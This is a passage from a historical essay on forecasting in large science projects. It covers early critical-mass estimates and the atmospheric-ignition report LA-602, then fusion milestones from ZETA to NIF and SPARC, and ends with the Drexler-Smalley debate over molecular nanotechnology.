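Here r is the critical radius, ν the number of neutrons per fission, σ_F the fission cross-section and σ_T the transport cross-section, which counts all collisions except those that leave the neutron moving forward. With modern values for everything else, a σ_F of 1.7 barns gives a critical mass of about 26 kilograms, and 0.4 barns gives about 540. A heavy bomber could carry even the larger amount, though supplying that much material would have been far harder. A careful physicist could therefore have supported the same conclusion with a range instead of the wrong number.

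The error mattered much more for cost and timing. Frisch and Peierls proposed separating the isotopes in 100,000 tubes, which would yield 100 grams a day. At that rate, 600 grams would take six days and 46 kilograms would take fifteen months. Their memorandum went to Henry Tizard, who headed a committee on the science of air warfare, and Tizard had the physicist George Thomson assemble experts to investigate. A plausible calculation by two competent physicists was enough to justify an investigation, and the memorandum didn't ask a government to build the plant at once.

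### Committees, measurements and a reactor

Thomson's group, code-named MAUD, had to find out whether the memorandum was right. James Chadwick noticed that the memorandum's cross-section was far too large to fit Tuve's data, and he began measurements on the Liverpool cyclotron with Frisch's help. In its report of July 1941, the MAUD Committee (1941) said that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but now judged a bomb practicable, with about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235. It recommended a different method of separation, in which a uranium gas diffuses through very fine mesh.

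The committee acknowledged that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale. It argued that any error in the critical size was most unlikely to be large enough to overturn the conclusion. Its estimates ranged from 9 kilograms, the likeliest figure, to a pessimistic 43. Mark Chadwick collected the inputs behind these and later estimates for a bare sphere:

| Estimate | Fission cross-section (barns) | Neutrons per fission | Critical mass (kg) |
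|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| MAUD, likeliest, 1941 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| MAUD, pessimistic, 1941 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 43 |
| Robert Oppenheimer, 1943 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 60 |
| Hans Bethe, 1943 | 1.6 | 2 | 83 |
| Modern value | 1.24 | 2.57 | 46 |

The pessimistic estimate of 1941 was nearly right, partly because it used too high a cross-section and too low a neutron count, and these errors cancelled out. The later estimates were less accurate, although physicists knew more by then.

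In the United States, Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, had a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton check the British results. In November 1941 the committee, reporting for the National Academy of Sciences (1941), estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235 and said that the exact amount within that range was not of major importance. It called the explosion "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". The review was a useful second opinion but not fully independent, because the committee used some British calculations and neither group had pure uranium-235 to measure.

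Compton's committee correctly expected bombs in three or four years. The MAUD estimate that there would be enough material for a bomb by the end of 1943 was about a year and a half too early. The American cost estimate of 80 to 130 million dollars was much less accurate. The project cost 15 to 25 times as much, though that also paid for a second kind of bomb, made from plutonium. Compton's committee had called its figures the roughest of estimates and asked for trial separation units and better measurements before anyone spent large sums.

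The US Army took over the work in August 1942. In December, Fermi's team in Chicago sustained a chain reaction in the first reactor, a pile of natural uranium and graphite, which settled the question that had been open in 1940. The reactor was only a partial test of the bomb, because it worked with slow neutrons and the bomb needed fast ones. Its main practical value was to show how to make plutonium by the kilogram.

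Los Alamos did not receive enough uranium-235 and plutonium to measure critical masses directly until early 1945. Experimenters added material a little at a time and recorded how much the assembly multiplied the neutrons from a source. This multiplication becomes infinite at the critical mass, so they plotted its inverse and extended the line to zero to find the critical mass without reaching it.

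The designers had planned to fire two pieces of plutonium together in a gun, but they discovered that reactor-made plutonium contains an isotope that splits spontaneously and would have set off the reaction too early. They had to invent a design that used explosives to squeeze the plutonium inwards, and they tested it in New Mexico in July 1945, in what was called the Trinity test. They trusted the gun design for the uranium bomb enough to use it on Hiroshima without a full test.

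### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, physicists at Berkeley also faced the opposite problem of showing that something would not happen. Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to trigger others, the fire would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's later description of the prospect as "the ultimate catastrophe". Bethe estimated that a chain reaction in the air was very unlikely, and the work went on.

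The best-known analysis is LA-602, a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote for Los Alamos National Laboratory a year after Trinity. LA-602 compares the rate at which hot air would gain energy from fusion with the rate at which it would lose energy. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out.

Where data were lacking, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" deliberately overestimated the danger. It assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most worrying reaction. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so it used the geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns, as the cross-section. The heated air also loses energy, because hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it as X-rays, and air is so transparent to X-rays that the energy escapes.

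The ratio of energy loss to energy gain, which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the safety factor, falls as the air gets hotter. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 forum post that works through their report, gives its lowest value as 1.6, which is close to 1, at roughly 100 billion degrees. A bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. The reaction would also need a large volume of hot air, because the fast particles from each fusion travel about 57 metres and would carry their energy out of a smaller one. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated that heating enough air would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, while the plutonium core used at Trinity was about nine centimetres across.

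They still left open a "distant" possibility of some less simple kind of burning, and they wanted more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the fusion of nitrogen and similar nuclei, without being told why anyone wanted the data. Their measurements showed that the report had overestimated the likelihood of fusion, as intended.

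Compton later told an interviewer that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The forum post gives reasons to doubt this. LA-602 compares energies and contains no such probability.

### A missing reaction at Castle Bravo

Exaggerating the known dangers, like any safety margin, does little to guard against omissions. Wiescher and Langanke point out that LA-602 did not consider the reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. Cosmic rays constantly cause the same reaction without igniting the air, so the omission did not affect the conclusion.

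A similar omission led the designers of a hydrogen bomb to underestimate its yield in the Castle Bravo test, which the United States carried out at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. They had predicted 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the bomb yielded 15. About 40 per cent of the lithium in its fuel was lithium-6, which the designers knew would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. They had treated the rest, lithium-7, as nearly inert, but fast neutrons in the explosion split it too and made much more tritium. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, irradiating islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

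The weapon designers were experienced and knew that the stakes were high, but they were still wrong by a factor of more than two. An error that large in the energy gained from fusion would have eliminated the 1.6 margin in LA-602. The conclusion would still have held because the bomb was also too small to heat enough air, by a margin of many powers of ten.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

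Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo to illustrate a general problem with calculations of very small risks. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster really gives the probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the whole probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

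Suppose that an argument puts a risk at 10⁻⁹, that it has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and that the risk is one in a hundred if it is flawed. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is ten thousand times the stated risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term. Making the calculation more precise, so that it gave 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁹, would change the answer by about one part in ten thousand.

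An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model, since the physics of neutrons and lithium was not in doubt. The bomb project also made an arithmetic error. Mark Chadwick put the inputs Oppenheimer listed in 1943 into Oppenheimer's formula and got 77 kilograms instead of 60. Ord and colleagues estimate how often arguments fail from retractions of scientific papers, which suggest a rate between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received close scrutiny. That estimate is rough because the data come mostly from medicine and many flawed papers are never retracted.

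The risk if the argument is flawed, P(X|not A), is even harder to estimate. A bad argument can have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues describe a safety analysis for a particle collider in which other researchers found a flaw after the machine had run for five years. Correcting it lowered the estimated risk. Anyone who sets this term at one in a hundred therefore needs a reason, just as whoever made the original calculation does. Otherwise a critic could make any harmless act look dangerous, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that when there is no plausible way for the act to cause disaster, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel.

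A second argument helps if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second term in the example above drops to 10⁻⁸. Measurement can help more, as it did at Oak Ridge, because it replaces an assumption. The fact that no bomb test has ignited the air is weaker evidence than it seems, since nobody would have survived to record an ignition.

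The correction matters most for claims of near certainty, such as the claim that an AI system is almost certainly safe. It matters much less for the claim that launched the bomb project. In 1941 James Chadwick told American visitors that, given pure uranium-235, there was a 99 per cent chance of an explosion. If his argument had a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, and the bomb would still have had an even chance of working if it was, the probability falls only to about 97 per cent, and a government at war would have made the same decision.

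## Fusion power: a measurable target and missed dates

Physicists exploded an atomic bomb less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and many expected fusion power to follow almost as quickly. Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov (2001), in *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion*, trace this confidence to the success of the bomb designers. Fusion, which joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, powers the Sun and has released energy in hydrogen bombs since 1952. Nobody doubted that the reaction worked, but researchers did not know whether a machine could control it and produce more energy than it used. No fusion plant sells electricity yet, but since 1955 researchers have been able to calculate how far an experiment is from its goal.

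### Lawson's energy balance

In 1955 John Lawson, of Harwell, Britain's atomic research laboratory, asked what conditions a fusion fuel must meet to release as much energy as it takes to heat it. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when they are very hot. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their atoms. Physicists measure plasma temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and one keV is about 11.6 million degrees.

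Each fusion makes a neutron, which flies out of the plasma, and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which stays and heats it. The plasma ignites when the alpha particles replace all the heat that it loses. In one cubic metre, the balance works as follows:

1. If there are n nuclei and n electrons, each with an average energy of 3T/2, the plasma holds 3nT of heat.
2. The confinement time τ is the time in which the plasma would lose that much heat, so it loses 3nT/τ every second.
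3. Half the nuclei are deuterium and half are tritium, so n²⟨σv⟩/4 fusions happen every second. The reactivity ⟨σv⟩ is the fusion cross-section times the relative speed of the nuclei, averaged over all their speeds.
4. Each alpha particle carries an energy ε, so the plasma gains n²⟨σv⟩ε/4 every second.

Ignition requires the gain to be at least as large as the loss, which gives

nτ ≥ 12T/(⟨σv⟩ε).

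At 15 keV the reactivity is about 2.7 × 10⁻²² cubic metres per second, and ε is 3,500 keV. The condition becomes

nτ ≥ (12 × 15)/(2.7 × 10⁻²² × 3,500) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre.

A magnetic machine might hold 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, about 250,000 times fewer than the number of molecules in the same volume of air. At that density, it would have to keep its heat for 1.9 seconds. A pellet that flies apart in a tenth of a nanosecond would have to be about 19 billion times denser than the fuel in the magnetic machine.

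This version omits the X-rays that hot electrons emit, which raise the requirement by about 6 per cent at 15 keV and by far more at lower temperatures. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, calculate that below 4.3 keV a plasma radiates more energy than its alpha particles supply. If the X-rays escape, such a plasma cannot ignite, however well a machine confines it.

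Few machines need to reach ignition. The usual measure of success is the gain Q, the fusion energy divided by the heating energy that the machine delivers to the fuel. Alpha particles carry a fifth of the fusion energy, so they supply a fraction Q/(Q + 5) of the plasma's heat. They supply one sixth of the heat at break-even, where Q is 1, and all of it at ignition, where Q is infinite.

Lawson's condition does not depend on whether a design uses magnets or lasers, so it sets the same target for every design that heats its fuel evenly. It cannot show whether any of them will reach that target.

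### When the triple product misleads

Researchers often multiply Lawson's nτ by the temperature to get the triple product nTτ, which must reach about 2.9 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre for ignition. The triple product is popular because nT measures the pressure that magnets have to hold. It also puts every experiment on a single scale.

But two plasmas with the same triple product can be at very different distances from ignition. Rearranging the energy balance shows why:

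alpha heating / heat loss = nTτ × ⟨σv⟩ε/(12T²).

The result depends on ⟨σv⟩/T² as well as on the triple product. This factor is near its maximum at 15 keV, less than half as large at 40 keV, and about an eighth as large at 2.6 keV.

Real machines have shown both effects. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) points out that the American machine TFTR set the triple-product record for its type in 1996 with nuclei at more than 40 keV, but its gain was only 0.27. The European machine JET reached a gain of 0.64 a year later without breaking that record. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, passed a triple product of 10²¹, which looks like break-even on a chart of triple products, but its fuel was far too cold at 2.6 keV. Wurzel and Hsu therefore advise readers to check the temperature behind any triple-product claim. Similar caution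 is useful when people use AI benchmarks as figures of merit.

### ZETA's neutrons

A figure of merit is only as reliable as the measurements used to calculate it. In 1957 Harwell began running ZETA, a ring-shaped machine that sent a large current through a plasma so that the current's magnetic field would squeeze it. ZETA held a plasma for more than a millisecond, compared with a few microseconds in earlier machines. On 30 August, while running on deuterium, it began to emit large numbers of neutrons, as expected if fusion were occurring.

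Harwell invited the press on 24 January 1958, and 400 journalists came. In *How the "Zeta fiasco" pulled fusion out of secrecy*, the international fusion project ITER reports that John Cockcroft, the head of British nuclear research, was cautious at first. He told the journalists that the neutrons had appeared in about the expected numbers, but that nobody had definitely proved they came from heat. When reporters pressed him, he put his confidence at 90 per cent, and the next morning's papers announced unlimited fuel. Harwell withdrew the claim less than four months later.

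The neutrons were real, but a hot plasma is not their only possible source. An instability in the plasma can create a strong electric field that accelerates a few nuclei, which then fuse with slower ones while the rest of the plasma stays too cool to be useful. Because a neutron count cannot distinguish the two explanations, physicists have to measure the neutrons' energies. A beam of fast nuclei gives more energy to neutrons that leave in its own direction, while random heat favours no direction. Physicists at Harwell later found that the neutrons' energies did differ with direction.

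Some people had foreseen the problem. The American astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer pointed out, in the same issue of *Nature* as the ZETA results, that the results did not fit the theory and seemed to require an unknown mechanism. A group in Moscow had detected neutrons from a similar discharge in July 1952. Shafranov and colleagues recount that Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet programme, insisted on thorough checks, and the excitement soon ended in disappointment. Igor Kurchatov, the head of their institute, lectured on this kind of discharge at Harwell in 1956, so the British had reason to demand more than a neutron count. Bas Pease, a later director of Britain's fusion laboratory at Culham, wrote in the foreword to Hendry and Lawson (1993), *Fusion Research in the UK 1945*, that excitement had overridden the leaders' judgement.

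### A British laser in Moscow

By the 1960s many physicists suspected that magnetic confinement would never work well enough. Plasmas in several machines leaked at about the rate predicted by Bohm diffusion, an empirical rule in which the leak rate is proportional to temperature. If the rule held in a reactor, a plasma two metres in radius at 15 keV, in a field of 5 tesla, would last about 4 milliseconds, while the example above requires 1.9 seconds. This scaling argument applied to the whole approach, but it was based on a pattern in existing machines, not a law of physics.

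In August 1968 Artsimovich announced that the Soviet T-3 had heated electrons to more than 10 million degrees and sustained its plasma for 10 to 20 milliseconds. The T-3 was a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that combines a strong magnetic field from coils with a current in the plasma. According to ITER's *August 1968*, the best American machine of Spitzer's type had never passed one million degrees or one millisecond. Mel Gottlieb, who directed the Princeton laboratory, objected that the Soviet team must have measured runaway electrons, a fast minority that can make a cool plasma look hot.

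Artsimovich invited his rivals to check. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* describes how a team from Culham arrived in the spring of 1969 with five tonnes of equipment and cut windows into the machine for a laser. Electrons that scatter laser light change its colour according to their speed, so the spread of colours shows how fast most of the electrons are moving. A few runaway electrons cannot produce the same spread. By early August the team had fired the laser into 88 plasmas. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), published in *Nature*, reported electron temperatures from 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, which agreed with other methods wherever the team could compare them.

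The laser measurement was persuasive because it addressed the sceptics' objection. It also used a different method from the Soviet measurement, so an error in one was unlikely to recur in the other, and the people operating the laser had no stake in a Soviet success. Princeton converted its machine into a tokamak and matched the T-3 results within six months. Harwell, by contrast, had offered the public a neutron count and its director's confidence, so outsiders could do little except believe him or wait.

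Even if T-3's nuclei had been as hot as its electrons, its triple product would still have been about 10,000 times too small for a power source. Because 1 keV is so cold for fusion, a deuterium-tritium plasma under those conditions would have regained only about a millionth of its lost heat from alpha particles.

### Ignition by simulation

Laser fusion compresses its fuel instead of holding it in place with magnets. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal can until it fills with X-rays. The X-rays blast the surface off a capsule of fuel, and the recoil crushes the rest inwards. A hot spot at the centre has to ignite and burn outwards before the fuel flies apart.

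Early estimates of the laser energy this would take were far too low. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Kim Budil, director of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs NIF, recalled that John Nuckolls had predicted about 1,000 joules some sixty years earlier. The experiment that succeeded used two million. Nuckolls's model had one dimension, the distance from the centre, so it could describe only a perfectly round implosion. A real capsule has bumps, and the X-rays push harder in some places than in others. Small ripples then grow as the shell accelerates, mixing cold material into the hot spot.

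NIF's designers had far better computers and simulated many of these effects. Their simulations led them to expect ignition by the end of September 2012, but the best shots of that campaign released only a few thousand joules of fusion energy from well over a million joules of laser light. The codes contained good physics, but no experiment had tested them at such pressures, and the designers had adjusted them to less demanding conditions. The failure counted much more against the simulations and that particular design than against the possibility of igniting fuel with lasers.

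Over the next decade the experimenters changed the capsules and laser pulses and compared each shot with the models. On 8 August 2021 the hot spot ignited and began to burn the surrounding fuel, with a gain of about 0.7. The shot did not meet the US National Academies' 1997 definition of ignition, which required more fusion energy out than laser energy in. Livermore could still have declared success, because physicists use the word "ignition" in several ways. On 5 December 2022 NIF reached a gain of 1.5. By May 2025, Wurzel and Hsu report, eight shots had passed 1, and the best, in April 2025, had reached 4.13.

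Before the December 2022 shot, a Livermore team led by Brian Spears made a more modest prediction, putting the chance of ignition at more than 70 per cent. They used a deep-learning model trained on many simulations and corrected with data from earlier shots, and published the work in 2025. One correct forecast is limited evidence, because it shifts the odds in the model's favour by a factor of only about two compared with a sceptic who gave the shot a 35 per cent chance. Still, the model gave a probability that later shots could test. But its task was easier than that of the simulations behind the 2012 target, since NIF had already come close to break-even and the new design was a small change from earlier ones.

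The triple product stopped being useful after ignition. NIF's best shots have lower values than some weaker ones, because fuel that burns well blows itself apart sooner, so researchers have to compare the gain itself.

### The case for SPARC

No magnetic fusion machine has broken even yet. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects its tokamak SPARC to be the first. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) gives a predicted output of 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power and a gain above 10. SPARC is only about the size of existing medium-sized tokamaks, so the prediction depends on its magnets.

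The scaling argument starts with the number of fusions in a cubic metre, which is proportional to n²⟨σv⟩. Between 10 and 20 keV the reactivity rises roughly as T², so fusion power rises as (nT)², the square of the pressure. A magnetic field B can hold a pressure proportional to B². If the plasma uses the same fraction of that limit, then

fusion power per cubic metre ∝ B⁴.

SPARC's design field is 12.2 tesla, and ITER's is 5.3. The stronger field would allow (12.2/5.3)⁴, or about 28 times, as much power from each cubic metre, so a small machine might produce as much power as a large one. The approach has some experimental support. Alcator C-Mod, a compact, high-field tokamak at MIT, set a record for plasma pressure in September 2016, and Graziano (2026), in *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power*, credits that work with helping to set the company's course.

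Gain also depends on confinement time, which is harder to predict. Physicists usually estimate it from a formula fitted to measurements on many tokamaks, in which confinement time increases with machine size and plasma current. A small error in this estimate can change the gain greatly. At a gain of 10, alpha particles supply two thirds of the plasma's heating. If the confinement time were half the predicted value at the same density and temperature, they would supply one third, and the gain would fall to 2.5, provided the heaters could deliver four times the power. If the confinement time were 50% longer than predicted, the plasma would ignite.

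The company's argument for break-even is therefore stronger than its argument for a gain of 10. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), an article on the company's own site, quotes its head of plasma physics as saying that SPARC is not "right at the threshold". The machine's formal goal is also lower than 10, at a gain of 2. Another reason for confidence is that SPARC has two ways to reach break-even, either at full field in an ordinary state or at a lower field in H-mode, a state in which the edge of the plasma holds heat better.

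H-mode also shows that engineers can use an effect long before theory can predict it. Experimenters discovered H-mode in 1982, but according to Lee (2026), in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*, nobody could reliably predict the heating power needed to reach it until a Swiss group published a model in 2026. Designers had used it for decades because they could measure it. Such measurements are good evidence within the range of past machines and weaker evidence outside it. SPARC would leave that range in an important respect, because its plasma would mostly heat itself. No tokamak has yet done this, and in JET's record shot alpha particles supplied only about 11 per cent of the heat.

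Reviewers of the early plans worried most about the magnets, which use a new superconductor. A large prototype worked in 2021, a second type in 2024, and by August 2026 the company had tested 13 of the main production magnets. These partial demonstrations largely answer the question about the magnets, but they provide no evidence about confinement. Trabish (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, reported that month that the chief executive described SPARC as "about 80% complete". The company then expected to start operating it in the coming months.

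### Seventy years of dates

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy by predicting that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within twenty years. Shafranov, who worked in the Soviet programme, later judged that this had come true "in a certain sense", since tokamaks had confined a hot plasma by 1975. That reading is generous, because no machine was close to break-even by then and most of Bhabha's listeners probably thought he meant power generation.

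| Forecast | Date given | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955: controlled release of fusion energy | 1975 | Hot confined plasma, no net energy |
| US government plan, 1976: demonstration plant, with the largest budget | 1990 | No plant, and the budget never came |
| NIF campaign: ignition | 2012 | Achieved in December 2022 |
| Helion Energy: electricity for Microsoft | 2028 | Open |
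| Commonwealth Fusion Systems: power plant on the grid | Early 2030s | Open |
| Steven Cowley, Princeton: pilot plant with net electricity | Late 2030s | Open |

Figures of merit show that fusion has progressed, although people often conclude from its missed dates that it has not. The share of heat that alpha particles could supply in a tokamak rose more than a hundred-thousandfold between T-3 in 1969 and JET in 1997. At that average pace, ignition would have followed about five years later, but JET's gain of 0.64 is still the record for a tokamak. JET's last campaigns, in 2021 and 2023, produced more total energy than before, up to 69 megajoules in one shot, but they aimed at long pulses and reached gains of only 0.33 and 0.37. The earlier improvement had come from building better and usually larger machines, and governments took decades to agree on the next one and build it. A forecaster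 who uses a figure of merit to predict a date therefore also has to predict who will pay for the next machine.

Some planners made that condition explicit. The American plan of 1976 projected an outcome for each of five budgets. The largest led to a demonstration plant in 1990, and the smallest led to no plant. American spending later fell below the smallest budget, so the absence of a plant neither refutes nor confirms the 1990 forecast, which depended on the largest. With more money, researchers might only have met the same difficulties sooner. Even full funding did not keep NIF on schedule. The government spent several billion dollars on the facility, and ignition still came ten years late.

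Lack of money is becoming a weaker excuse for missed dates. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) reports that fusion companies raised 3.8 billion dollars in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The article also gives a reason to discount these companies' dates. Investors want to see a route to revenue, so a founder who predicts a plant for 2055 will find it hard to raise money. Cowley, who directs the Princeton laboratory and does not have to attract such investors, expects a pilot plant to need about ten years of testing and puts the first commercial reactor around the middle of the century. But public laboratories, including the one that set NIF's missed date, have their own budgets to defend.

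### From gain to a plant that pays

The December 2022 shot at NIF released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The size of the gain depends on which energy input one divides by. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target, which gives the official gain of 1.5. In this kind of experiment, about 0.6 per cent of the laser energy typically reaches the hot spot, or about 12 kilojoules here, which gives a ratio of roughly 250. The lasers drew about 422 megajoules of electricity, which gives a ratio of 0.007.

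A power plant has to turn its heat into electricity and use some of that to run itself. Wurzel and Hsu define the engineering gain as the electricity sold divided by the electricity fed back:

Q_eng = η_e η_h (Q + 1) − 1,

where η_e is the fraction of the plant's heat that becomes electricity and η_h the fraction of the electricity fed back that reaches the fuel or target as heating. Suppose η_e is 0.4. If a magnetic plant has an η_h of 0.5, it sells nothing until Q exceeds 4. At a Q of 10 it feeds back almost half of its electricity, and at 20 about a quarter. A laser plant with an η_h of 0.1 needs a Q of about 100 to do as well. This is roughly why Wurzel and Hsu put the gains likely to be needed for practical power at 20 for magnetic machines and 100 for lasers. With lasers as inefficient as NIF's, a plant would need a gain of more than 500 just to supply itself.

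Even with a sufficient gain, most of the engineering would remain to be done. NIF fires at most a few times a day, but a laser power plant would have to fire several times a second. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experiments to produce substantial fusion power within the next decade, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds, too short to be useful to a grid operator. Neutrons damage the walls of the machine and make them radioactive, and the engineer Mohamed Abdou has warned that one failure inside the plasma chamber could take months to repair. Tritium is so rare that a plant burning it would have to breed its own, which researchers have so far done only in the laboratory.

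Lawson's condition doesn't account for any of these problems. According to Wurzel and Hsu, most private fusion companies have chosen designs that are further from ignition than tokamaks and lasers because they expect those designs to be cheaper to turn into a power plant and easier for the public to accept.

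## Molecular nanotechnology: a detailed design with few experiments

Unlike fusion researchers, who can check each machine against Lawson's condition, advocates of molecular nanotechnology had no machine to check. Drexler proposed the idea in a 1981 paper, popularised it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the details in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which became the book *Nanosystems* a year later. For three decades, experiments lagged far behind the book's calculations, so advocates and critics argued mostly about how much calculation can establish without experiments.

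### Building by holding molecules

Chemists usually dissolve molecules in a liquid and let heat knock them together from every direction. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a tool holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot so that it reacts only there. In one of his examples, a tool pushes a reactive carbon group into a strained double bond on the workpiece. The tool then twists through 90 degrees to break one bond and pulls away to break another, leaving carbon behind.

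The arm that holds the tool would be about 100 nanometres long and 30 wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Freitas and Merkle count 4 million atoms in it, arranged in 49 parts, and it would work in a vacuum at room temperature. In a desktop factory, conveyors and larger arms would join small pieces into bigger ones until the product was large enough to hold. That product could be another factory. Drexler used a scaling argument to show that these factories would be fast. If a part is a million times smaller and moves at the same speed, it finishes each stroke in a millionth of the time, so a kilogram of the smaller machinery makes a million times as much in the same time.

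Drexler's existence proof was the ribosome, a molecular machine in living cells that reads genetic instructions and joins amino acids in the order they specify to make a protein. It shows that molecules can build other molecules under programmed control. But ribosomes are soft, work in water and make one family of products, whereas Drexler wanted stiff machines that would work in a vacuum and make many kinds of products. The physicist Richard Jones, on his blog Soft Machines, called cell biology compelling evidence that some form of radical nanotechnology is possible, but no evidence that Drexler's version would work.

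The argument that the arm would be accurate depends on its stiffness. Heat makes the tip wobble sideways by a typical distance

σ = √(kT/s),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and s the stiffness. Suppose the stiffness is 10 newtons per metre. At room temperature σ is then about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms are about 0.15 nanometres apart, more than seven times as far, so the tip strays to the wrong atom roughly once in 10¹³ attempts. If the arm is half as stiff, it does so once in ten million. Drexler's own calculations gave an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ for a mature machine. According to Freitas and Merkle, the simplest assembler in *Nanosystems* could tolerate 10⁻⁸.

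These rates are so low because the wobble follows a bell curve, whose tails shrink extremely fast. The rates cover only errors of position. A tool in exactly the right place might still cause the wrong reaction, and the chemist Richard Smalley thought it usually would.

### Fingers and enzymes

The best-known dispute began in September 2001, when Smalley wrote in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* that Drexler's robots would never be built. He pictured a robot that picks up atoms one at a time. An atom's bonds depend on its neighbours, so the robot would have to control several atoms at once, with a finger for each. The fingers would also be made of atoms, which would make them too thick for enough of them to fit around the reaction. Smalley called this the fat fingers problem. He also thought the fingers would be sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger carrying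 it and not come off.

Drexler replied in an open letter, which the magazine C&EN printed on 1 December 2003, followed by three more letters, in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would position reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours without help. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers.

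Smalley welcomed this as agreement that fingers cannot work. He thought the same objection ruled out positioning whole molecules, since a molecule has more atoms to control and would need even more fingers. In response to the remark about enzymes, he argued that a machine containing something like an enzyme would need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern industry. A machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it.

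In his second letter, Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes. Arms and conveyors would bring molecules together, as solvents and heat do in ordinary chemistry, and chemical groups placed beside the reaction could imitate a solvent's effects. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose different conditions or a different target. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond, and Drexler expected positional control to extend what they could do.

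Smalley made a better objection in his last letter than in his first article. He accepted that a robot arm could make two molecules react by pushing them together, but said the result would usually be the wrong one. A reaction follows a path through the positions of many atoms, while an arm controls only a few directions of motion. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way.

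Drexler and Smalley answered each other directly only on Smalley's objection about fingers. Drexler was right that the objection did not apply to *Nanosystems*, because it was an argument that one kind of gripper was impossible. He was less fair in calling it a straw man. *Engines of Creation* had promised assemblers that would bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern, adding a few at a time", and a chemist could easily read that as describing machines that handle atoms one by one.

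Drexler had mentioned enzymes to show that molecules can be positioned without fingers, but Smalley replied as if enzymes were components of the machine. Smalley's claim that enzymes work only in water was also too strong. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) cites the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis, which does not operate in a watery environment.

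Drexler and Smalley's real disagreement was over how many reactions would work, and neither had the experiments to settle it. An arm does not have to steer every atom, because atoms move by themselves towards arrangements with lower energy. The designer needs a starting position from which the easiest path to lower energy leads to the intended product. Drexler thought chemists could find many such positions, and cited computer models by Ralph Merkle and others. Smalley relied on a chemist's experience of how often reactions go wrong.

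### From no strategy to no possibility

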